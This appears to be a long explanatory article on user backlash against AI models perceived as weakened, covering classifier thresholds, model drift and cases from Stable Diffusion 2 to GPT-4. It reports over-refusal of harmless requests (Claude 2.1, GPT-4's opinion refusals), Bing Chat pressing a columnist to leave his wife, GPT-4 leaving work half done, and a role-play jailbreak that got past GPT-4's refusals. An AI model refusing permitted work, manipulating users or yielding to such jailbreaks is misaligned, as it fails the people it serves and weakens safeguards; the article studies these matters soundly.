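# User backlash against AI models that seem weakened, and its effect on safety measures

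## Why a model can seem weaker, and what a company can do about complaints

User backlash against weakened AI models is protest by people who believe that a chatbot, coding assistant or image generator they use has got worse. It has been a regular part of commercial generative AI since 2022. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each faced it several times. Users call a model "nerfed" when they think its maker deliberately weakened it after release. The word comes from video games, where developers "nerf" a weapon that is too powerful.

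Many of these protests concern safety measures, which are anything a company adds to a model or product to prevent harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filters, limits on use, or a switch to another model partway through a conversation. Others concern a bug or a change the company made to save time or money, and some arise when nothing in the product has changed. These causes are hard to tell apart from outside the company, and sometimes from inside it. The difference matters because a company that loosens a filter in response to complaints about a bug reduces protection without fixing the bug.

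### The layers of a deployed chatbot

A chatbot has several parts, and only one of them is a model in the strict sense. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) uses "model" only for the weights, the numbers that are set in training and usually stay fixed after release. The surrounding system includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before the user's text) and any database the chatbot searches. A company can swap in new weights without changing the product's name. The result is one kind of drift, a change over time in how a model sold under one name behaves.

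A company can change the other layers at any time. In April 2026 Anthropic added a request for shorter answers to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool. The change turned out to lower performance by 3% on one of the company's evaluations, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A reasoning setting controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers, and more time generally produces a better answer. Safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag requests and answers that may be harmful, can stop a reply. Routing determines which model receives a request. In March 2026 OpenAI began moving paying users who had hit their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which did not appear in the model menu, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

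A model can also seem weaker because of the serving software, the programs that run its weights on a company's chips. This is easiest to see with open-weight models, which other companies can download and sell access to. After users reported odd test scores for the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking, its developers traced a good part of them to wrong decoding settings, which control how the system picks each next word. They then found that results differed widely between their own service and other providers', according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave output statistically different from that of Meta's published weights. Providers may compress the weights to cut costs or alter them to add a feature, possibly without telling customers.

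*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding (prompt, memory, tools, interface) and C is the context in which people use the product. Testing M alone cannot determine B unless S and C stay fixed, and they seldom do in real products. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing AI systems that businesses buy, makes a similar point about benchmark scores. If a test never checks the serving route, its results cannot show whether the model failed or the route refused the request.

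Users are worse placed than testers because they see only the answers. Their complaints are decent evidence that the answers have got worse, but poor evidence about which layer of the product changed. Because the model is only one of those layers, a company can truthfully say that it has not changed the model when the product has in fact declined.

### Four causes of complaint

Finding the layer that caused a weaker answer does not explain why it happened. A system may send a request to a smaller model because a classifier flagged the request, because the user has reached a usage limit, or because of a bug, and the user gets the same weaker answer in each case.

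When a safety measure makes a model seem weaker, the user usually sees a refusal or a reroute, which companies also call a fallback. A hidden safeguard, however, changes or weakens an answer without any notice to the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic put one into its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 and then agreed to make it visible.

Changes to speed and cost settings produce similar complaints. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on problems at its Standard and Light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. The same update also reduced thinking time by mistake at the Extended setting, which people select because they want longer thought. OpenAI restored the Extended setting on 4 February. Subscribers who complained during those 25 days that Extended had become shallower were right, but the cause was unrelated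 to safety.

Software faults are harder to recognise because their effects come and go. InfoQ (2025) summarised Anthropic's account of three overlapping bugs in August and September 2025. In its worst hour, one bug affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, so most people using it then would have seen nothing wrong. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports did not point to a single cause.

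The remaining possibility is that the model stayed the same and users' standards rose. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this on Chatbot Arena, a public site where a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". They kept only votes on pairs of models with fixed versions, which left 1,260,967 votes between May 2023 and August 2024. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Among fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase for every pair. In the 2024 data, voters who chose one of the two answers picked the stronger model about as often at the end as at the start, so they had become harder to please but could still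 tell better answers from worse ones.

Chen and his co-authors tested other explanations. After they controlled for the prompt's language, content, difficulty and length, the monthly rise in rejections fell only to 1.57 points. Returning voters grew harsher over time, and later newcomers were harsher on their first recorded vote than earlier ones. Rejections rose significantly for seventeen of eighteen models that had received many judgments, so a company tracking each model separately would have concluded that seventeen unchanged models had got worse.

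The study has limitations. The voting log contains no prompt or answer text, so users may have started asking harder questions without the difficulty labels showing it. It is also impossible to tell from a vote whether a user has raised their standards or is reading more closely. Arena's visitors enjoy comparing AI models, so they may not be typical users. Finally, a rise of under two points a month can explain complaints that build over several months, but it does not explain a sudden surge over a weekend well.

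The tasks users bring to a model change over time, as do their standards. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided a million real requests to OpenAI models, made from April 2023 to May 2024, into twelve periods they call months. They trained models on earlier requests and compared them with copies also trained on later ones. In one test, on requests from month 7, a model with training data up to month 3 lost 53% of the comparisons and won about 30%. These models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial chatbot, so the size of the gap can't be applied to ChatGPT or Claude. The finding that requests change is more likely to generalize, and it means an assistant can disappoint users because they are giving it different work.

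### How a safety classifier trades one error for another

Of these causes, only the safety measure sets a user's convenience against harm to other people, and a company that uses a classifier balances the two by choosing a numerical threshold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one way to build such a system. The company writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow, and uses it to generate artificial examples for training the classifier. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for example, but not the synthesis of the most restricted chemical-weapons agents. The trained classifier gives each exchange a score, in effect an estimate of how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above the threshold, the system blocks the answer or reroutes the request; otherwise the user notices nothing.

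Some harmless requests score as high as harmful ones. For example, a nurse worried about an overdose may type the same sentence as a would-be poisoner. If the company lowers the threshold, the classifier catches more harmful requests but also more harmless ones (false positives), and raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 3% of the 999,900 harmless ones. That makes 99 correct flags and 29,997 wrong ones, so only about 1 flag in 300 is right. Even a good classifier can produce far more wrong flags than correct ones when only 1 session in 10,000 is harmful, because a small error rate applies to so many harmless sessions. Suppose the company then responds to complaints by switching to a narrower filter that cuts wrong flags by 85% but catches only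 95% of harmful sessions.

| Invented example: 1,000,000 sessions, 100 harmful | Broad filter | Narrower filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | 29,997 | about 4,500 |
| Harmful sessions caught | 99 | 95 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 1 | 5 |
| Flags that are right | about 1 in 300 | about 1 in 48 |

The narrower filter spares about 25,500 harmless sessions and misses four more harmful ones, a ratio of roughly 6,400 to 1. The better choice depends on what those four sessions contain. The narrower filter is clearly better if the worst outcome is an offensive poem, but a reasonable company might keep the broad filter and put up with users' anger if the worst outcome is usable help with a pathogen.

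Users notice when false positives fall, because the assistant refuses fewer of their harmless requests, but they cannot see missed harmful sessions rise from 1 to 5. The company also has trouble seeing this increase, because a harmful request that the classifier misses stays unflagged in the logs until a later check or an incident reveals it. To estimate misses, companies pay testers to attack the system and count the attacks that get through.

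When missing a dangerous request could do far more harm than blocking a harmless one, a company may deliberately set the classifier's threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. These requests make up the safety margin, and Anthropic used a wide one for Claude Fable 5, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The margin gives some protection against people who try to trick the classifier, because a rewording that slightly lowers a request's score may let a probably harmless request through but still leave a dangerous one blocked.

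A low threshold produces more false positives for some users than for others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, which are written at expert level. A working chemist may therefore have many harmless questions flagged even when the average false-positive rate across all traffic is low. This helps to explain why some of the angriest complaints about a filter can come from specialists while most users never encounter it.

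Engineers can also choose the false positive rate they are willing to accept and set the threshold to match. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated several of Anthropic's classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public sample of real conversations, then had testers try to bypass them.

Besides moving the threshold, a company can build a better classifier, which can reduce both kinds of error at once. In the system that Cunningham and his co-authors recommend, a small detector reads the main model's internal activity on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a more careful classifier. A false alarm at the detector therefore uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal. Over a month of live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the original classifiers of 2025. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because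 the older design refused only 0.073% in the paper's side-by-side table. The larger gain was in resistance to attack, where testers found about 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, down from about 0.019. A company that promises fewer false positives with no loss of protection may be right if it has retrained its classifier, but the promise is hard to believe if it has only raised the threshold.

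### Five responses, and the channels of pressure

A company that faces complaints about a safety measure has five basic responses.

- It can withdraw the measure, so that requests it used to stop get the model's ordinary answer.
- It can narrow the measure so that it applies to fewer requests, by raising a threshold, retraining a classifier or exempting a topic.
- It can disclose the measure, telling users that it exists or notifying them each time it acts. Disclosure alone frees no blocked request, but it lets users tell a safeguard from a bad answer.
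- It can gate the measure: the public keeps the restricted version, and vetted users get one with fewer restrictions. The common name is trusted access. OpenAI does this with GPT-Rosalind, which university labs can use for life-science research only after approval.
- It can keep the measure as it is, with or without an explanation.

A company can combine these responses. In a single August 2026 announcement, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic narrowed one filter, kept it for the riskier requests, and promised trusted access to professionals.

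A company can reverse a speed setting or fix a bug without weakening a safety measure. When OpenAI restored the Extended setting's thinking time, it made responses slower but removed no safeguards. It is harder to tell whether other changes weaken safety. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut needless caveats and dead ends, citing user feedback. It presented this as a change to tone and conversational flow, but a caveat may be a safety measure or just a verbal habit.

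Complaints put pressure on companies through cancelled subscriptions, press coverage, developer forums and rivals' offers. *Model selection not being honored*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that ChatGPT seemed to hand translation and grammar requests to the faster Instant model even when the user had selected GPT-5.2 Thinking, and it includes a threat to cancel and move to competitors. AI companies also watch each other closely. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to keep ChatGPT from falling behind Claude and Google's Gemini, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025).

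Forums give companies evidence as well as pressure. Anthropic said that users who sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples allowed it to find the faults in Claude Code. The press can also get a company to make a public commitment, as when an Anthropic spokesperson, in comments to Fortune, apologised for the hidden limit in Fable 5.

All these channels are well suited to reporting false positives, because those happen to customers. But when a safeguard misses a harmful request, the person hurt may not be a subscriber and may never learn that a chatbot played a part. Pressure to catch such requests comes mostly from hired testers, outside researchers and governments.

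## Early cases, 2022 to 2024: Stable Diffusion 2, Bing Chat, Replika and Claude 2.1

Between November 2022 and March 2024, four companies loosened restrictions that users had complained about. Stability AI did so within about two weeks, Microsoft in steps, Luka only for some customers, and Anthropic by releasing new models. They also handled the risks that had prompted the restrictions differently.

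### Stable Diffusion 2.0: a filter on the training data

Stable Diffusion generates images from written descriptions. The London company Stability AI released it in 2022 with open weights, so anyone could run it on a home computer and train it further. For version 2.0, in November 2022, the company filtered adult images out of the training data, according to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, explaining the reason to users on the chat service Discord: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." NSFW ("not safe for work") here means sexual material.

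Mostaque was concerned that an image generator can combine things it has learned separately. A model trained on pornography and on ordinary photographs of children may be able to produce sexual images of children without having seen any. Filtering the finished pictures does little to prevent this in an open model because, as *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) points out, users can easily get around the filter. The remaining option was to filter the training data.

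The filter was a classifier from LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the index of billions of web images behind the training set. It gave each image a score, p_unsafe, from 0 to 1. Stability AI set the threshold at 0.1, which its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* calls "conservative", and so discarded even images that the classifier rated 85% likely to be harmless. The company acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had removed so many ordinary pictures of people that users had to work harder to generate people.

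Users accused the company of censorship and restricting artistic freedom. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for unrestricted models, and one of its moderators compared an image generator to a brush, which does not limit what an artist can paint. Mostaque replied that users could put sexual content back by training the model further. He added that no critic had given a good reason for publishing a model that contained both sexual images and images of children.

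Some of the anger concerned a change that the adult-content filter had not caused and that loosening it could not have reversed. Adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a game artist, to a prompt no longer produced the expected look. Many users assumed that Stability AI had removed artists from the data, which Mostaque denied. Version 2.0 used a new text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers the image model can use. OpenAI had trained the old encoder on data that included many artists and celebrities, while the new encoder's data included far fewer. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume that the company also wanted to avoid legal action.

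Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December 2022. "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters," it wrote, adding that the new setting still removed adult content but produced fewer false positives. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a catalogue page that reproduces the model's technical details, reports that the developers trained version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps at the filter's old threshold of 0.1 and then for 155,000 steps at 0.98. At 0.98, the filter removes only images that the classifier is almost certain are unsafe.

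Version 2.1 was built on 2.0, so only about 8% of its training used the looser data, according to the step counts on the two pages. But because the filter used the same classifier with a higher threshold, it must have let some explicit images back in along with the beach photographs and portraits. The announcement of 2.1 reports the drop in false positives but gives no figure for the explicit images that got through.

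Stable Diffusion 2.0 could still generate nudity despite its strict filter. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) tested models on prompts chosen to draw out inappropriate images. On the sexual prompts, version 1.4 produced inappropriate content 35% of the time and version 2.0 29%, according to automatic detectors that raise many false alarms. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* also found that 2.0 could generate nudity, and *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) found the same of 2.1. These tests compare the filtered versions with 1.4, not with each other, so they do not measure the effect of changing the filter threshold from 0.1 to 0.98.

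The filter had a much clearer effect on which model people chose. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) counted search results for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" and found more than 179,345 for the version 1 models, 128 for the version 2 models and more than 300,000 for SDXL, a later model from Stability AI. The counts depend partly on how popular each version was, and version 2 disappointed many users for other reasons. Still, a more than thousandfold gap suggests people who wanted sexual images found version 2 of little use, even 2.1, which had a looser filter.

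Many users kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the New York company Runway ML had released in October 2022. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that an older version was still "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery", and attributed this partly to users' dissatisfaction with the filtered versions. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that Thiel also found more than 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse in LAION's index. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said of the older model, "We can't take that back", because many people already had it on their own machines.

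So the filter protected against misuse of Stable Diffusion 2, but the hazard continued in version 1.5. Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, reports in *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) that offenders most often used versions of 1.5 that hobbyists had trained further on adult material. Thorn thinks careful filtering by the original developers would have had limited effect unless those hobbyists had filtered too, but it still considers the developers' filtering essential.

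Runway ML removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its download page in August 2024, as ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported, but Thorn found that other sites still offered it. Stability AI kept filtering its training data. Since 31 July 2025, its policy has also banned people from generating sexually explicit content with its models, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, responded by removing Stability AI's main models from its online generator. Such a ban works on companies that host models but has little effect on someone running an old copy at home.

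### Bing Chat: a limit on the length of conversations

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to early users in February 2023. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's own servers, so the company could change it for everyone at once. Within days, people were posting conversations in which it was rude, became "emotional" or revealed internal information. In the most famous conversation, it told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

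On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns per session and fifty per day (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023). A turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth, the user had to clear the conversation and start a new topic. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explains that the company set the limits because very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. A chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so one strange exchange makes later ones more likely, and clearing the conversation removes that influence.

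Microsoft also argued that few people would notice the limit, saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had fifty or more messages. But the 1% figure is weak evidence of how many conversations a five-turn limit would affect, since a six-turn conversation has only about a dozen messages.

The limit drew a backlash on social media, and Microsoft began raising it within days. The Bing team said it intended to bring back longer chats and was working on how to do so responsibly, as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

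| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| Within the next week | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |

When Microsoft raised the daily limit to 100 turns, it also stopped counting ordinary searches towards the total, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). Microsoft did not issue a press release when it raised the session limit to eight turns. An executive, Mikhail Parakhin, confirmed the change on Twitter, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023). Another executive, Yusuf Mehdi, announced the March 8 increase in a message reproduced by Digital Trends (2023), saying that steady progress on quality had given the company confidence to expand the testing.

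Microsoft also began testing a choice of tone (*The new Bing and Edge*). Users could ask for precise answers, which were shorter and more focused on search, or creative ones, which were longer and chattier. This met some of the demand for a livelier chatbot without making it the default for everyone.

By Microsoft's account, it dealt with the hazard by improving the model, and it kept a limit on conversation length that it gradually raised as it worked. Raising the limit in small steps was sensible because the company could check each time whether the problem had returned. The evidence that the model improved is thin, though, because Mehdi didn't report how often long conversations went wrong before or after the changes. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to hurry, since Bing had just passed 100 million daily active users, largely because of the chatbot, according to Windows Central's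 *Everything new for Bing*.

The five-turn limit lasted less than a week, but Microsoft kept capping sessions for months afterward. It later raised the session limit again, and it renamed the product Copilot in November 2023.

### Replika: the removal of erotic role-play

Luka's dispute with its users began the same month and was much more painful for them. Its app, Replika, offers an AI companion that a user can treat as a friend, partner or spouse. Subscribers, who paid $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, could engage in sexual role-play with it. About half of all users considered their relationship with their companion romantic.

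On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. It strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, though the order applied only to Italy. Companions that had flirted back the day before now answered "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), the source for this account, presents the removal as a response to the order.

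Users reportedly did not know why their companions had changed or how long the change would last. On Reddit and Discord, people described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and some said they were in crisis. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. The users wanted their old companions back rather than a more capable product.

De Freitas and colleagues ran five studies on how deep these attachments were and how the update had affected them. For the first, they recruited 101 volunteers from four Replika forums on Reddit, with a mean age of 30.8 and 23% of them women. Each volunteer answered the same questions about eight relationships, in random order: a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close relative, a favourite brand, a frequently used app, and their Replika. For one question, they rated from 1 to 100 how much they could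 count on each when things went wrong. Active users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend.

In the second study, users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology. The third used the February update as a natural experiment, comparing forum posts from before and after the removal. It found a rise in the reactions people have when they lose a partner, including mourning and worse mental health. Earlier research could not show whether companion apps harmed people or whether people who were already struggling were more likely to use them. The update helps separate these two explanations because users did not choose when the company made this sudden change.

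The researchers attribute the distress to "identity discontinuity", the feeling that users were no longer talking to the same companion. Their last two studies examine the implications of that idea. One offers people the option of going back to the original companion, and the other looks at changes intended as improvements. If the explanation is right, a new feature that makes a companion colder or less personal could also hurt users. In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, Ru (2026) applies the idea to robots, proposing that people give some traits more weight than others when deciding whether a changed machine is still the same one, and that shared history and the way it usually responds to them may matter a great deal. On that view, an update could seem to replace a companion even if its name and face stayed the same. Many users reacted similarly when OpenAI withdrew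 GPT-4o in 2025.

The findings apply to a narrow group. People who join a Replika forum and volunteer for a survey about the app are probably more attached to it than the average user, and the researchers do not claim that their samples represent the general population. Forum posts also come from the users with the most to say. An increase in posts about grief shows that the update hurt some people badly, but not what share of the app's roughly 2.5 million users they made up.

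Luka partly reversed the change on 24 March 2023, seven weeks after the order. Anyone who had signed up before 1 February could go back to their original companion, with erotic role-play restored, but later customers did not get that option. This addressed the harm caused by the removal, since only existing users had lost anything. It did less to address the original risk to minors, because a sign-up date does not show a person's age. Only the new age checks would have stopped a minor who had joined in January from regaining access.

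In 2025 the Italian regulator fined Luka €5 million, partly because the company had no age verification before the 2023 order. The regulator also found that the age checks introduced since then were still deficient. Luka had launched a separate app for romantic role-play, Blush, in June 2023. In Replika, Luka kept its restriction on sexual content for newer accounts but allowed the content again for older ones, relying on its age checks.

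### Claude 2.1: refusals of harmless requests

Anthropic released Claude 2.1 on 21 November 2023 and advertised its honesty. In the company's tests, it made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0, partly because it was more likely to say that it did not know. Users soon found it too ready to refuse requests, a problem that came from how Anthropic had trained it. In a widely shared example, someone asked how to kill all the Python processes on a computer, a routine way to stop programs written in Python. Claude refused, apparently because of the word "kill". Visitors to Chatbot Arena, the voting site, also ranked Claude 2.1 below both Claude 2.0 and the original Claude, although their votes do not show whether refusals were the reason.

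Not all of this reluctance came from safety training. In a popular test using long documents, the tester hid one sentence about San Francisco in a large collection of unrelated essays and asked Claude about it. Claude often replied that the documents did not contain enough information. Anthropic found in December 2023 that starting Claude's answer with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" raised its score from 27% to 98%, which showed that Claude could already find the sentence. Anthropic explained that it had trained Claude to avoid claims that a document does not properly support, and a sentence so out of place looked like weak support. Users could easily have mistaken this for the excessive caution behind the Python refusal.

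When Anthropic introduced the Claude 3 models on 4 March 2024, it listed fewer refusals among their improvements. It admitted that earlier models had often refused unnecessarily, in ways that suggested they had not understood the context. The Claude 3 model card gives results on XSTest, a public set of about two hundred harmless questions worded to look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Claude 2.1 wrongly refused 35.1% of these questions, and Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the new models, refused 9%. Both rates are much higher than users would see in ordinary conversation, because the questions are designed to cause mistakes. The smaller, cheaper Claude 3 models improved less than Opus.

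A model could reach 9% by refusing fewer requests of every kind, including harmful ones. To check for that, Anthropic also tested its models on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, which it divided into toxic and non-toxic requests. It reported that the Claude 3 models still recognised real harm but refused harmless requests much less often. If so, Anthropic had improved the models' judgment rather than just accepting more risk, although it was testing its own product.

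By the time Anthropic retired Claude 2.1 in July 2025, the company no longer relied only on training its models to refuse requests about the most dangerous subjects. In May 2025 it had released Claude Opus 4 with separate safety classifiers aimed at requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Because the classifiers covered this small group of serious threats, Anthropic could make the model itself more willing to answer everyday questions.

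## GPT-4 in 2023: did the model get worse, and how can anyone tell?

By the summer of 2023, many regular users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, were convinced that it had got worse since its release in March. One widely viewed claim was that OpenAI had lowered its quality to save computing time and money. OpenAI denied this, but many of those complaining saw the denial as another deception. In July, a study by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley seemed to prove them right, and journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. The study shows that GPT-4 behaved very differently in June than in March, but it contains much less evidence that the model had lost ability.

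### What changed between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. OpenAI offered both to developers through its API, which lets their programs send requests to a model. The researchers gave both versions the same questions, so neither harder requests nor rising expectations could explain a difference. They did the same with GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model.

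The first version of the paper had four tests. In the mathematics test, the researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. For coding, they took 50 recent "easy" problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and sent each reply unedited to the site's automatic checker. They also asked 100 sensitive questions that a chatbot is not supposed to answer, and read every response to check whether it answered directly. The fourth test was a set of visual puzzles written as grids of numbers, on which both models improved by about two percentage points.

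In October the team published a revised version, which corrected the two tests that had drawn criticism and added several others.

| GPT-4's results | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers only: correct (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Primes and non-primes: correct (revised) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passes exactly as delivered (both versions) | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passes once extra text is removed (revised) | 52% | 70% |
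| Sensitive questions answered (both versions) | 21% | 5% |
| Sensitive questions answered after a jailbreak prompt (both versions) | 78% | 31% |
| Opinion-poll questions answered (revised) | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| US medical licensing exam: correct (revised) | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions that require searching Wikipedia: correct (revised) | 1.2% | 37.8% |

### Behaviour and ability

Before the end of July, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published a reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They distinguished what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires its abilities in pre-training, which takes months and happens only once per model. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, makes it behave like a chatbot and can bring out or suppress those abilities. Because companies fine-tune regularly, a model's behaviour can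 change a lot between versions while its abilities stay much the same.

The prime-number test could not distinguish between these because all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 non-primes, choosing numbers with no factor below 30 so that the model could not use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, while the June version nearly always answered that it was not. Neither version usually did the arithmetic. The March version would list the possible divisors and then state, without checking them, that none worked. The fall from 97.6% to 2.4% was mostly a change in which answer the model guessed.

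When Chen and colleagues added non-primes, the drop in accuracy was smaller, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that gives the same answer every time scores 50% on an even mix of primes and non-primes, so the June version did about as well as that. The March version did better, possibly because some of the new numbers were easier than the ones the Princeton pair had chosen. For example, 4323 is divisible by 3.

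The June version put three backquotes and the word "python" around its code. A chat window displays such code in a box, but LeetCode's checker rejects it. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the coding result reversed, and the June version solved more problems than the March version. Formatting also distorted the Wikipedia result, but in the June version's favor. The March version sometimes found the correct answer but wrote it in a form that the surrounding software could not read, so some of the apparent improvement in June was an improvement in format.

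Another test in the revised paper shows why users could still have had good reason to complain. The researchers asked GPT-4 to count the "happy" numbers in a range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Without any advice on method, accuracy rose from 27.0% in the March version to 32.0% in the June version. With an instruction to work step by step, it fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, because the June version largely ignored the instruction. Someone who had relied on that prompt since March would have started getting much less accurate answers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that such a user would find little comfort in knowing that the ability still exists but needs a different prompt.

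The drop on the medical exam is more likely to be a real loss, but it was only about four points. About 12% of GPT-4's answers differed between the versions, so the June model corrected some old mistakes while making new ones. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. His co-author Matei Zaharia said they were not accusing OpenAI of weakening GPT-4 on purpose.

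### The safety change in the data

This criticism does not undermine the study's finding closest to a safety change, the fall in GPT-4's answers to sensitive questions, and the Princeton reply did not dispute it. The drop from 21 answers in 100 to 5 is too large to put down to chance. GPT-4's answer rate also fell, from 78% in March to 31% in June, when Chen and colleagues added a popular jailbreak, a prompt that tells a story and asks the chatbot to play an amoral character who answers anything. They thought OpenAI had probably deployed a stronger safety layer. GPT-3.5 answered slightly more of the plain questions in June than in March, up from 2% to 8%, and still answered 96% of them under the jailbreak in June.

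The test contained only questions that a chatbot should decline, so it measures how often GPT-4 answered harmful requests, not how often it refused harmless ones. The opinion survey gives a hint about harmless requests. Its 1,506 questions came from ordinary public polls, on subjects such as whether the United States will become less important in the world. By June, GPT-4 was declining more than three quarters of them, saying that an AI has no personal opinions. OpenAI may have wanted that neutrality, but a user who had received answers in March would reasonably have called it a new refusal. GPT-4 also often gave a paragraph of reasons for declining a sensitive question in March, but by June it typically apologised in one sentence.

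OpenAI addressed the complaints on 20 July in an update to its *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). It wrote that most of its measurements had improved but performance on some tasks might get worse. It also named refusal behaviour among the things it was trying to improve, which fits with a deliberate change. After customer feedback, it postponed the March version's retirement from September 2023 to at least June 2024.

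Letting developers keep the old version was a sensible remedy for those whose software had stopped working, and it left the stricter version as the default. The drawback for safety was that the old version still had its weaknesses, and the March version was far easier to jailbreak.

### The "lazy" GPT-4 of late 2023

That winter users complained again, this time that ChatGPT refused tasks or left them half done, for instance by writing a comment such as "…add logic here…" in place of code. On 8 December OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional", according to Search Engine Roundtable. It added that a difference in the model's behaviour might affect only some prompts and that customers and employees could take a long time to notice it. By that reasoning, a change made on 11 November could have made the model worse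 and led to the complaints that spread in December.

The most popular explanation was that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. Rob Lynch, who worked at a legal data company, tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo, the newest version, the same coding task with different dates in the system prompt. The 477 answers with a May date averaged 4,298 characters, and the 477 with a December date averaged 4,086 (quoted in Willison, 2023). If the date made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in four million tries.

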